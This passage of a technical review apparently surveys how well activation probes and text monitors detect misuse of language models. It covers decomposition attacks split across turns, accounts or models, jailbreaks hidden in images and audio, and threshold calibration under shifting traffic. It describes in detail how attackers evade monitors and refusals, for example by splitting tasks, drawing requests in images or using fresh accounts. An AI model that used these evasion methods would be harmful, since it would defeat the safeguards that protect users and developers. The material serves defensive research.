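If the pieces are all in one prompt, the model has to reassemble the request before it can answer, much as it has to decode a cipher. The harmful task should therefore appear in the activations at some layer and token, although a probe could still miss it at a strict threshold. The whole task can also appear in the activations when the pieces are spread across one conversation. If they are spread across separate sessions, no single set of activations contains the whole task, so a better probe couldn't recover it.

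A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no test of an activation probe on decomposed tasks, so the published evidence concerns monitors that process text. The closest work on activations is by Das and Fioretto, whose detector tracks attempts to extract private information across a conversation.

### Pieces within one conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested text monitors on tasks split into several requests within one conversation with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. It used 582 harmful and 583 benign request sequences from DecomposedHarm, a public dataset. The harmful sequences have 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools' output.

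Each monitor is a language model that rates messages for suspicion from 1 to 10 and flags a conversation once a rating reaches the threshold. Sequential monitors process the whole conversation up to the message they are rating. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The last column is the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag came at the right time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task.

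| What the monitor rates | AUROC | Detection rate, at most 10% false alarms | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without the history | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The combined intent of the requests, with the history | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, with the history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model call extracted from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

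Access to the history helped, but the monitor without it still did surprisingly well, partly because the supposedly innocuous pieces were often harmful. In many conversations, the agent did something harmful several requests before the one that completed the task. In one, it drafted a phishing email early on and sent the stolen passwords to the attacker much later. A monitor also has many chances to flag a long conversation.

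The low figures in the last column come almost entirely from early flags, often on preparatory steps. They matter little if the aim is to stop misuse, since an early flag still stops it. The timing figures are also optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the evaluation data, and choosing them on separate data lowered the shares by about 12 percentage points on average. With most of the models tested, the monitors that rate actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, which is more troubling for ordinary use.

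These results don't carry over directly to probes. Pramod and colleagues did not test monitors with access to activations. A text monitor can reread the earlier requests, whereas a probe depends on the model having combined them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Crescendo experiments suggest that earlier turns can make activations on harmful text look more benign. A developer could instead score each message separately and keep a running sum, but innocuous pieces would add little to it.

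### Pieces sent to separate accounts or models

Attackers already spread tasks over sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a case that Anthropic published in November 2025. Attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets. The attackers' software split the operation into small jobs that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

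In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) credit a 2023 paper by David Glukhov and colleagues with the argument that refusals can't guarantee safety, because some harmful tasks are combinations of benign ones. They then showed that an attacker can divide the work between two models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model that complies does the easy but harmful part.

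One experiment paired each of 100 programming problems with three security flaws, making 300 tasks. In each task, the attacker wanted working code that contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure version, and Llama 2 70B then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged 42.7% of the results successful. Alone, Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus never did. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24.3% of the time alone and 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4's judgements are imperfect, but they would have to be very biased to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

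A probe on Claude would have processed only a request for secure code, because the harmful step ran on a model outside the developer's control.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker learns from permitted answers. A small model under the attacker's control breaks a dangerous multiple-choice question into subquestions, sends them to a larger model, and uses the answers to choose an option. The test used biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flags when someone asks them outright, and the same guard model screened the subquestions and the answers. If p is the attacker's confidence in the correct option before the attack and q the confidence afterwards, the score is:

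leakage = q · ln(q / p)

A rise from 10% to 90% scores 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, since the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

With Mistral-7B as the attacker's model, decomposition scored 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until another complies. The guard model raised an average of 0.34 flags per decomposition attack, which typically took six exchanges, and 1.15 per PAIR attack. With a Llama model as the attacker, decomposition scored 0.59 and PAIR scored 0.28, while average flags per attack fell to 0.03 for decomposition and 0.13 for PAIR. Decomposition also scored higher than PAIR on chemistry, although the difference was not statistically significant with Mistral.

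### The limit on a detector that sees one piece

How well any detector can do on single pieces depends on how much the pieces of harmful tasks differ from benign requests. Let P be the probability distribution of harmful pieces and Q that of benign requests. P(A) is the probability that a harmful piece belongs to some set of texts A. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference that any set can produce:

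TV(P, Q) = the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A detector flags some set of texts F, so its detection rate is P(F) and its false-alarm rate is Q(F). The bound follows in two lines:

P(F) − Q(F) ≤ TV(P, Q)

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance between the pieces and benign requests is 0.05 and the developer accepts 1% false alarms, a detector can catch at most 6% of the pieces. This limit applies to probes as well as to guard models and human reviewers, because a probe's score depends on activations that the model computes from the text. More training data can bring a detector closer to the limit but can't raise it.

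At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector may catch fewer than 6% of harmful pieces. Suppose 25% of harmful pieces and 20% of benign requests ask about log files, and the two groups are otherwise identical. The distance between them is 0.05, but a detector that flags every question about log files has a 20% false-alarm rate. To lower that rate to 1%, it can flag only one in twenty of those questions at random, which catches 1.25% of the harmful pieces. Reaching 6% requires the difference to lie in texts that benign users rarely send, such as a kind of question that makes up 6% of harmful pieces and 1% of benign requests.

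The total variation distance (TV) also limits the AUROC, which can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, or about 0.55 when TV is 0.05. A measured AUROC therefore gives a lower bound on the distance.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) provide such measurements in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They used language models to split up questions that safety-trained models refuse, and related questions that the models answer, then tested whether detectors could tell the two groups of pieces apart. Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 when the attacker used jailbreaks. After fine-tuning on a fifth of the data, it reached 0.76 on pieces and 0.89 on jailbreaks. An AUROC of 0.60 implies a distance of at least 0.11, and 0.76 implies at least 0.31, so these pieces were partly distinguishable from benign requests. Many of them also triggered the target models' safeguards.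 GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces, compared with about 1% of the original questions.

Brown and colleagues also plotted hidden states of Llama-3-8B in two dimensions. Jailbreaks lay near the refused questions, and most pieces lay near the harmless ones. The plot suggests that the pieces would be hard for a probe to detect, but it isn't a test, because a probe could use a direction that a two-dimensional plot doesn't preserve.

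How well detectors separate the pieces of a harmful task from benign requests depends on which benign requests are used for comparison. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared pieces of harmful programming tasks with benign requests for exactly the same functions. Five of the eight detectors separated requests for these functions from unrelated traffic with an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.99. Several also seemed to separate the harmful pieces from their benign counterparts almost perfectly, but only because the benign prompts all began with the same 162 characters. Without that opening, the AUROCs fell to between 0.49 and 0.54. A developer can therefore get a low overall false-alarm rate on decomposed tasks by flagging a whole subject that few users ask about, but those users would lose access.

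The limit applies to single pieces, and an attacker usually needs all of them. If a detector blocks each piece independently with probability 6%, all seven pieces of a task get through about 65% of the time (0.94⁷). The detector would interrupt the other 35% of such attacks, and 6.8% of benign users who send seven requests would have at least one blocked. This protection assumes the attacker gives up after one blocked request, which a real attacker has little reason to do.

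### Linking pieces to one user

A service that can link requests to the same user can count weak signals over time. For example, if a detector flagged 6% of harmful pieces and 1% of ordinary requests, independently of one another, the service could act only when a user had collected several flags.

| Linked requests | Flags needed | Attacker caught | Ordinary user caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 piece | 1 | 6% | 1% |
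| 20 pieces | 2 | 34% | 1.7% |
| 100 pieces | 4 | 86% | 1.8% |
| 20 pieces among 80 ordinary requests | 4 | 14% | 1.8% |

The last column assumes that the ordinary user sends the same total number of requests. Linking 100 pieces turns a nearly useless detector into a fairly good one. Mixing the pieces with ordinary requests undoes much of the gain, and sending each piece from a new account returns detection to the rate in the first row. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, may also trigger the detector 6% of the time. After 100 requests, the service would flag the tester as often as the attacker, because linking requests can't separate people who ask for the same things for different reasons.

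In a 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested linking each user's requests, using simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests each. Their system keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and gives them to a language model, which decides whether the user is harmful. With Llama-3-70B, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because newer harmless messages can push out harmful ones. Even so, adding enough harmless requests raised the false-alarm rate considerably for every classifier.

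Linking the pieces becomes harder when the attacker uses several accounts. In the 2026 study, Brown and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b direct agents running GPT-5.2, each with a fresh context and a narrow task presented as ordinary engineering. On a set of difficult security exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none on its own and 37% to 40% when directing the agents. A standard monitor, which processes one context at a time, caught nearly all attacks split up within a single context at a modest false-alarm rate, but only about a fifth of those spread over separate contexts.

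Their defence groups similar requests from all accounts. It works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a vector, and the system assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. The cluster stores its most suspicious requests, without duplicates.
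4. If a request scores high, or the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions, a language model examines the related requests together and decides whether to refuse.

The fourth step is rare, so about 99% of requests see almost no added delay. In a simulated stream with ten times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing at least once in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With 100 times as many benign conversations, the system caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At that rate, either would refuse at least once in about 400 benign conversations in a stream of 27,200 benign conversations and 272 harmful ones. Real traffic probably contains far more benign conversations per attack, and the advantage was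 already shrinking.

### What linking costs

Similar requests can come from different people, and Sun and colleagues prove that the text alone isn't enough to tell whether they do. They compare two situations in which several accounts ask for the parts of a harmful tool. The accounts belong to a single attacker in one situation and to unrelated people who never share the answers in the other, but the requests, their order and the accounts' visible details are the same. Anything the service computes from the requests, including activations, is also the same, so no detector can respond differently to the two situations. Distinguishing them takes evidence from another source, such as verified identities or payment records.

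Without such evidence, a service has to block benign users to stop attacks. An attack fails if the service blocks one necessary piece, so the defence that refuses the fewest requests picks one piece per task and refuses it to everyone. Sun and colleagues' main test set has 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces. If each piece has one benign counterpart, this defence refuses 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 25%. A service that can refuse only 1% of benign requests can use the defence about 4% of the time, so about 96% of attacks succeed.

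They then tested ten policies, including one with no defence, on these tasks and 11,393 real counterparts written by language models and checked by automatic tests. Each policy could block at most 1% of the counterparts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. With the best practical defence within these limits, 97.6% of attacks succeeded in the main evaluation. Letting attackers retry blocked requests removed most of the protection any defence had offered.

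One of the ten policies had exact information about which function each request would provide, and its results show the trade-off in linking requests most clearly. When it kept a single record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the benign counterparts, because it combined requests from unrelated users. When it kept one record per account and the attacker used a new account for each piece, it blocked no benign requests but also stopped no attacks.

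Account history can help if benign users have established accounts and attackers don't. In a test with perfect knowledge of the functions, refusing new accounts stopped every attacker who tried only once, but also blocked about 0.8% of the benign counterparts. When benign users also arrived through new accounts, that share rose to 17.5%, so the policy is practical only if the service has few newcomers with legitimate reasons to ask.

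Stronger links between sessions and accounts reduce users' privacy. To compare accounts, a service has to store users' requests and examine them alongside those of strangers. Verifying identities also excludes people who can't or won't provide documents. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor as a surveillance mechanism over user interactions. This is especially true of a monitor that combines a person's sessions, because it judges the overall purpose even of users whose individual requests are all harmless.

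## Images and audio

A multimodal model accepts images or audio as well as text, so an attacker can put a harmful request in a picture or a recording. An attacker can also split a task, pairing neutral text with an image that supplies the harmful part. Both parts reach the same model together, unlike a task split across separate accounts, so the model's activations could reflect the whole task. It is less clear whether a probe trained on text would recognise the task.

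### From pictures and sound to tokens

An image encoder cuts a picture into a grid of small patches and computes a vector for each. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A small network, the projector, then converts each vector into the format the language model uses for its tokens. Audio works similarly, but the encoder cuts a recording into short slices of time. The language model processes the resulting tokens and any text as one sequence.

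The activation vectors have the same length as for text, so a developer can apply a text-trained probe unchanged. If the user types a question after a picture, the question's last token can draw on all the image tokens before it. Mean pooling is riskier, because a 12-token question after 576 image tokens makes up only 2% of the tokens averaged.

What the model has to do before a probe can detect the harm depends on where the harm is:

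| Where the harm is | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | A graphic image with a request to describe it | Recognise what the picture shows |
| In text drawn in the picture | A harmful request typeset as an image, next to a neutral instruction | Read the text |
| In the combination | A photo of a weapon with a question about assembling "this" | Connect the word to the object |
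| In the typed text, next to a picture with optimized pixels | A plain harmful question with a picture altered to prevent refusal | Keep its signal of harm despite the altered pixels |

### Whether the text signal carries over

Training a projector lets a language model use images, but it doesn't necessarily connect them to the parts of the model that handle refusal. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared pairs of normal queries with pairs containing one normal and one malicious query in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The two kinds of pair diverged at about layers 9 to 20 for text, but not for malicious images.

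*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in ten vision-language models. Disabling 48 to 130 "text safety neurons" per model cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on familiar data, while disabling their visual counterparts had no systematic effect.

Both results suggest that a probe trained on text to predict refusal would miss harmful pictures. They are weaker evidence about a probe for harm, since a model can represent harm without refusing. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) computed the difference between models' average activations on harmful text they refused and on risky image-text pairs they answered. Adding this difference to the activations made refusal more likely, and at some layers it affected risky pairs more than benign ones. The activations therefore seem to contain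 some information that separates risky pairs from benign ones, although the experiment didn't test a detector.

Adding images can shift all of a text-trained probe's scores, even if it still ranks harmful inputs above benign ones. Suppose the probe scores harmful text +3 and benign text −3, and any image adds 5. Harmful inputs with images then score 8 and benign ones 2, so a threshold of 0 flags both, though the AUROC is still 1. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports this kind of shift. Safe and unsafe images both fell on the refusal side of a direction computed from text, and separated correctly only after the researchers removed the dominant visual component. That correction needs activations from images, but it may not need labelled attacks.

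### What the image detectors learned from

Four groups have built activation-based detectors for images. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2025) looks for signs that the model is about to refuse. Verma and colleagues extended OMNIGUARD, their multilingual classifier, to images and speech. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu et al., 2025) looks for inputs that differ from ordinary safe ones. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares each input with its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection. The table also includes GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, because Liang and colleagues tested a version trained on text.

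| Detector | Data behind it | Text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Refusal words from replies to harmful image-text prompts, and 12 example prompts, most with pictures | No |
| OMNIGUARD, images | 3,024 harmful and 517 benign image-text pairs | No |
| OMNIGUARD, audio | English prompts converted to synthetic speech | No |
| Liang and colleagues' detector (LoD) | Safe and unsafe questions, each with a generated picture | No |
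| SALLIE | About 65,000 text and image inputs | No |
| GradSafe, adapted | ToxicChat prompts | Yes |

None of the four activation-based detectors was trained only on text, so their results on images don't measure transfer from text. A direct test would apply a text-trained probe unchanged to images and compare it with a probe trained on images.

### HiddenDetect and OMNIGUARD

HiddenDetect has no trained classifier. At each layer, it uses the model's own output matrix to convert the last token's activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. It then computes the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector that marks refusal words such as "sorry". The sum over a range of layers is roughly the final score. Jiang and colleagues tested three vision-language models and report these AUROCs:

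| Test set | Medium of the attacks | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | text | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigStep instructions | text | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| FigStep images | text drawn in pictures | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |
| MM-SafetyBench | mostly pictures | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |

The two FigStep rows use different benign inputs. In a separate experiment with the same benign inputs for both versions, the AUROC was 0.925 for text and 0.830 for images. Those benign inputs all included images, which may have made the text attacks easier to distinguish from them, so this is only rough evidence that putting a request in an image makes it harder to detect.

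Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaked at later layers for jailbreaks with generated images than for text jailbreaks, so a layer chosen on text could be too early for images. On Gemma 3, a search by Azov and colleagues similarly selected the first half of the layers for text and the second half for images.

Other groups got much worse results with HiddenDetect on some attacks. Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.453 on LLaVA for MML, an attack that encrypts the request and relies on the model to decrypt it. When Azov and colleagues set a strict threshold to keep false alarms rare, HiddenDetect missed all 200 FigStep images. That result is compatible with the AUROC of 0.846, because AUROC gives little weight to performance at such low false-alarm rates.

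For OMNIGUARD, Verma and colleagues first looked for layers where a picture and its caption produce similar activations. In Molmo-7B, the similarity peaked at layer 22 of 28. Molmo also wrote the captions, so they describe what the model recognised in the pictures. Captions written by people might produce less similar activations.

The classifier at that layer flagged an average of 95.4% of harmful image-text pairs across six benchmarks. When requests were drawn as text in images, it flagged 98.8% to 100% of those that were rotated, mirrored or disguised in two other ways, but only 0.4% of those in base64. Molmo may not be able to read base64 from an image, in which case the miss would be harmless. The benchmarks appear to contain only harmful queries, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because 85% of the training pairs were harmful, which could bias the classifier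 towards flagging.

### Detecting jailbreaks without jailbreak labels

Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid learning the marks of particular attacks, so their detector, LoD, never trains on jailbreaks. It works in two stages:

1. A linear classifier at each layer learns to separate unsafe questions from safe ones, using 100 pairs. The unsafe questions come from AdvBench and the safe ones from GQA, a set of questions about pictures. An image generator made a matching picture for each. The system keeps the layers where accuracy is at least 90%, so each input becomes a list S of probabilities, one per layer.
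2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to reproduce these lists for 320 safe inputs. The score of a new input is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between S and its reconstruction.

Suppose there are three layers, and the autoencoder has learned to output values near 0.1. A safe input with S = (0.05, 0.1, 0.05) has an error of 0.005. An attack that lowers the probabilities only to (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) has an error of 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.70. The detector thus flags unusual patterns across layers even if no single layer gives a confident prediction.

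The test used five attacks. MML encrypts the request, JOOD transforms it into an unfamiliar form, and HADES combines constructed images with perturbations. VAJM optimizes an image's pixels, and UMK optimizes both the pixels and a text prefix. Against 400 safe questions from SEED-Bench, LoD's AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every attack on all three models. With safe questions from MM-Vet2 instead, it was lower:

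| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.891 |
| JOOD | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| HADES | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| VAJM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| UMK | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.990 |

These are good results for attacks absent from training, but LoD may partly detect unfamiliarity instead of harm. On LLaVA, the average error was 0.107 on MM-Vet2, compared with 0.0095 on SEED-Bench. Liang and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.075, and the highest error on MM-Vet2 was 0.747. For the average to reach 0.107, at least about 5% of MM-Vet2's harmless questions must exceed the threshold, and the true share is probably much higher.

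The layer classifiers may also have learned a surface cue, since AdvBench consists mostly of commands and GQA of questions about pictures. The classifiers passed 90% accuracy by the fourth layer. Liang and colleagues suggest that pictures make the concept of safety emerge in earlier layers, but differences in vocabulary could also plausibly explain high accuracy that early. Testing the classifiers on harmless requests put through the same five attacks would help to separate these explanations.

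Liang and colleagues also report that GradSafe generalizes poorly after adaptation on labelled ToxicChat prompts. Their AUROCs, with SEED-Bench as the safe set, show a more mixed picture:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL, unadapted | Qwen2.5-VL, adapted | CogVLM, unadapted | CogVLM, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| JOOD | 0.915 | 0.357 | 0.452 | 0.544 |
| HADES | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.542 | 0.984 |
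| VAJM | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.973 |
| UMK | 0.966 | 0.978 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| Average | 0.953 | 0.854 | 0.755 | 0.892 |

Adapting GradSafe ruined its detection of JOOD on Qwen2.5-VL but improved its detection of most attacks on CogVLM. The published LLaVA figures are identical for the adapted and unadapted versions, probably because of a copying error. The results show only that a detector adapted on text can do very well on four image attacks and fail on the fifth. Of the results here, these come closest to testing transfer from text to images, although GradSafe uses gradients rather than activations.

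### SALLIE and the effect of calibration

SALLIE takes the last token's activation at each layer and finds the k most similar activations in its training collection. The layer's score is the share of those neighbours that are malicious, and the final score is the average of these scores over a range of layers. The malicious class includes both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Azov and colleagues chose the settings on validation data, with a target false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Full calibration selects k, the layer range, the amount of compression and the threshold separately for each model and medium. Threshold-only calibration reuses settings chosen on Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5 and adjusts only the threshold. The table shows error rates on the test data. Azov and colleagues did not use Gemma 4 to choose the shared settings, so it is the best test of whether they transfer.

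| Model and medium | False alarms, full | Misses, full | False alarms, threshold only | Misses, threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, text | 6.0% | 23.2% | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 3, images | 0.0% | 29.3% | 0.0% | 45.5% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.5% | 34.3% | 0.5% | 42.1% |
| Phi-3.5, images | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.2% | 60.1% | 2.0% | 80.6% |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.0% | 71.8% | 0.2% | 77.2% |
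| Gemma 4, text | not tested | not tested | 2.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 4, images | not tested | not tested | 0.7% | 3.6% |

More tuning usually reduced misses, but on images given to Phi-3.5 it raised false alarms to about a hundred times the target. The fully calibrated detector used 11 neighbours in each of eight layers and a threshold of 0.06, so about six malicious neighbours out of 88 triggered an alarm. This worked on the validation images, but only 1,000 of those were benign, all from one collection. On the benign test images, it flagged 5% of MM-Vet, 9% of HallusionBench and 37% of the 60 inputs from LLaVA-Bench. A developer relying on the validation data would have chosen this version over the better one.

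The 646 image attacks in the test came from three sources that did not supply training data:

- FigStep has 200 harmful requests drawn in pictures. The training images may include similar ones, since 6,000 came from a broad collection of image jailbreaks, so FigStep isn't necessarily an unseen family.
- VPI-Bench has 306 visual prompt injections against agents that operate a computer.
- Astra has 140 text injections, which Azov and colleagues drew in a layout absent from training.

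On Phi-3.5, fully calibrated SALLIE caught every attack from all three sources. On Gemma 3, it caught 99% of VPI-Bench attacks and 76% of FigStep attacks but no Astra attacks. When the activations were averaged over all tokens instead of taken from the last one, it caught 76% of Astra attacks, so Gemma 3's activations did contain a usable signal. The same change raised the false alarm rate on text above 80% for both models.

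Azov and colleagues did not test SALLIE without images in its training collection. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, text and images occupied different regions, so an image's nearest neighbours are probably other images. If so, the image results mostly measure transfer from some image attacks to others.

### Audio

Speech might be an easier case than pictures, because a spoken request can contain exactly the same words as a typed one. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues that a text and its spoken version should produce closely aligned activations in the middle and later layers of models trained on both. It expresses the remaining difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If that divergence is at most δ, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how differently any probe on those activations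 can behave:

|share flagged as speech − share flagged as text| ≤ √(δ/2)

With δ = 0.02, the two shares can differ by at most 10 percentage points. At δ = 2 or above, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A small δ is a demanding condition, because δ is infinite if any classifier can tell speech from text perfectly. A probe can still transfer in that case if switching between speech and text doesn't change activations along the probe's direction.

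Verma and colleagues found the closest match between recordings and transcripts at layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B. They trained OMNIGUARD's audio classifier at that layer on synthetic speech, so the results below don't show how well a text-trained probe would work on audio. The comparison column gives OMNIGUARD's accuracy on the same benchmarks when the prompts are English text.

| Benchmark | Speech | Text |
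|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| HarmBench | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Forbidden Questions | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Jigsaw | 82.0% | 93.2% |

Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, is the only one of the four datasets that includes benign text, and the drop for speech is largest on it. The text classifier used a 70-billion-parameter model, so part of the drop could be because the audio model is smaller.

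Most of OMNIGUARD's audio tests used the same speech synthesizer as its training data. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes benchmarks that convert text jailbreaks into speech from "audio-native" ones, which change properties such as pitch, speaking rate, accent and emotional tone. OMNIGUARD was tested on converted benchmarks. Verma and colleagues report no results on audio-native ones, where the words may stay the same while the sound differs from anything in training.

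## Thresholds and calibration when traffic changes

A probe can keep ranking attacks above benign prompts on new data and still fail in use, because a monitoring system flags prompts whose scores cross a threshold. Tsatsos, for instance, found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. Researchers call such failures calibration problems, but they use "calibration" for two different properties.

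### Two meanings of calibration

Probability calibration means that scores match frequencies, so that 90% of the prompts with a score of 0.9 are attacks. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the inputs into bins by score and compute

ECE = the sum over all bins of (inputs in the bin / all inputs) × |average score in the bin − share of attacks in the bin|

An expected calibration error below 0.05 generally counts as good, according to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of probes that judge medical answers. If the error is larger, a developer can use labelled data to fit a new conversion from score to probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

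Threshold calibration means that a threshold keeps its promised false-alarm rate. Only the scores of benign inputs matter for this.

A probe's threshold and calibration can both fail while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose its scores z on benign prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer sets the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. New traffic then raises every score by 0.8, for attacks and benign prompts alike. The ranking doesn't change, but the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, and every probability computed from z is now too high. The same shift would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to 6.3% and a 0.1% rate to 1.1%, so the relative increase is largest for the strictest targets.

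If attacks become rarer or more common but the attacks and benign prompts are otherwise the same, a probe's false-alarm rate and AUROC don't change, but its probabilities become wrong. If half of the probe's training prompts were attacks, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a prompt is an attack. In traffic where one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the odds are 9,999 times lower, which gives a probability of about 0.09%. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities by subtracting ln 9,999, or about 9.2, from the logit z.

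A low ECE is weak evidence that a detector can identify rare attacks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, warns that a constant prediction can look good if it matches the overall share of positive labels. In the traffic above, a detector that scored every prompt 0.0001 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) reports that a version of Prompt Guard 2 had an expected calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone, which were scams and misinformation hidden in emails and tables. The test set had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so even an error of 0.907 on every attack would add only about 0.065 to the overall figure. Biswas also set thresholds for three text classifiers at a 1% false-alarm rate on one benign collection and kept them fixed. The miss rate then ranged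 from 1% to 97%, depending on the classifier and the type of attack. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less, so a cascade that escalates only uncertain cases would let most of them through.

### Thresholds from curated prompts on real traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues measured threshold calibration for four detectors that use a model's internals: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe. They added a text-only baseline, windowed perplexity, which flags passages that a language model rates as improbable. The threshold follows a standard rule:

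τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x; R) for all prompts x in C

α is the target false-alarm rate, C is the calibration set, and R is the reference data, the examples the detector was trained on or compares prompts with. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 5%, about ten score above the threshold τ.

Each threshold was set on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then applied to 500 benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The table shows the resulting false-alarm rates, which should all have been 5%.

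| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, the linear probe's false-alarm rate ranged from 15.2% to 25.6%, and 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the high rates either, since MTK thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms.

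Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe may come from their reference data, which include other Dolly prompts and may therefore lower the scores of the Dolly calibration prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no reference data and missed the target on every model. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

### Detection by attack family

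Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the false-alarm rates close to 5% but lowered detection. GradSafe's average detection rate over the twelve attack families on Mistral fell from 75.4% to 35.0%. The next table shows MTK's detection rate for each family at the ToxicChat threshold, with AUROC in brackets.

| Family | Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
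| SAA | Optimized suffix | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| nanoGCG | Optimized suffix | 42.9% (0.914) | 95.2% (0.991) | 87.6% (0.978) | 92.2% (0.985) |
| Zulu | Translation | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
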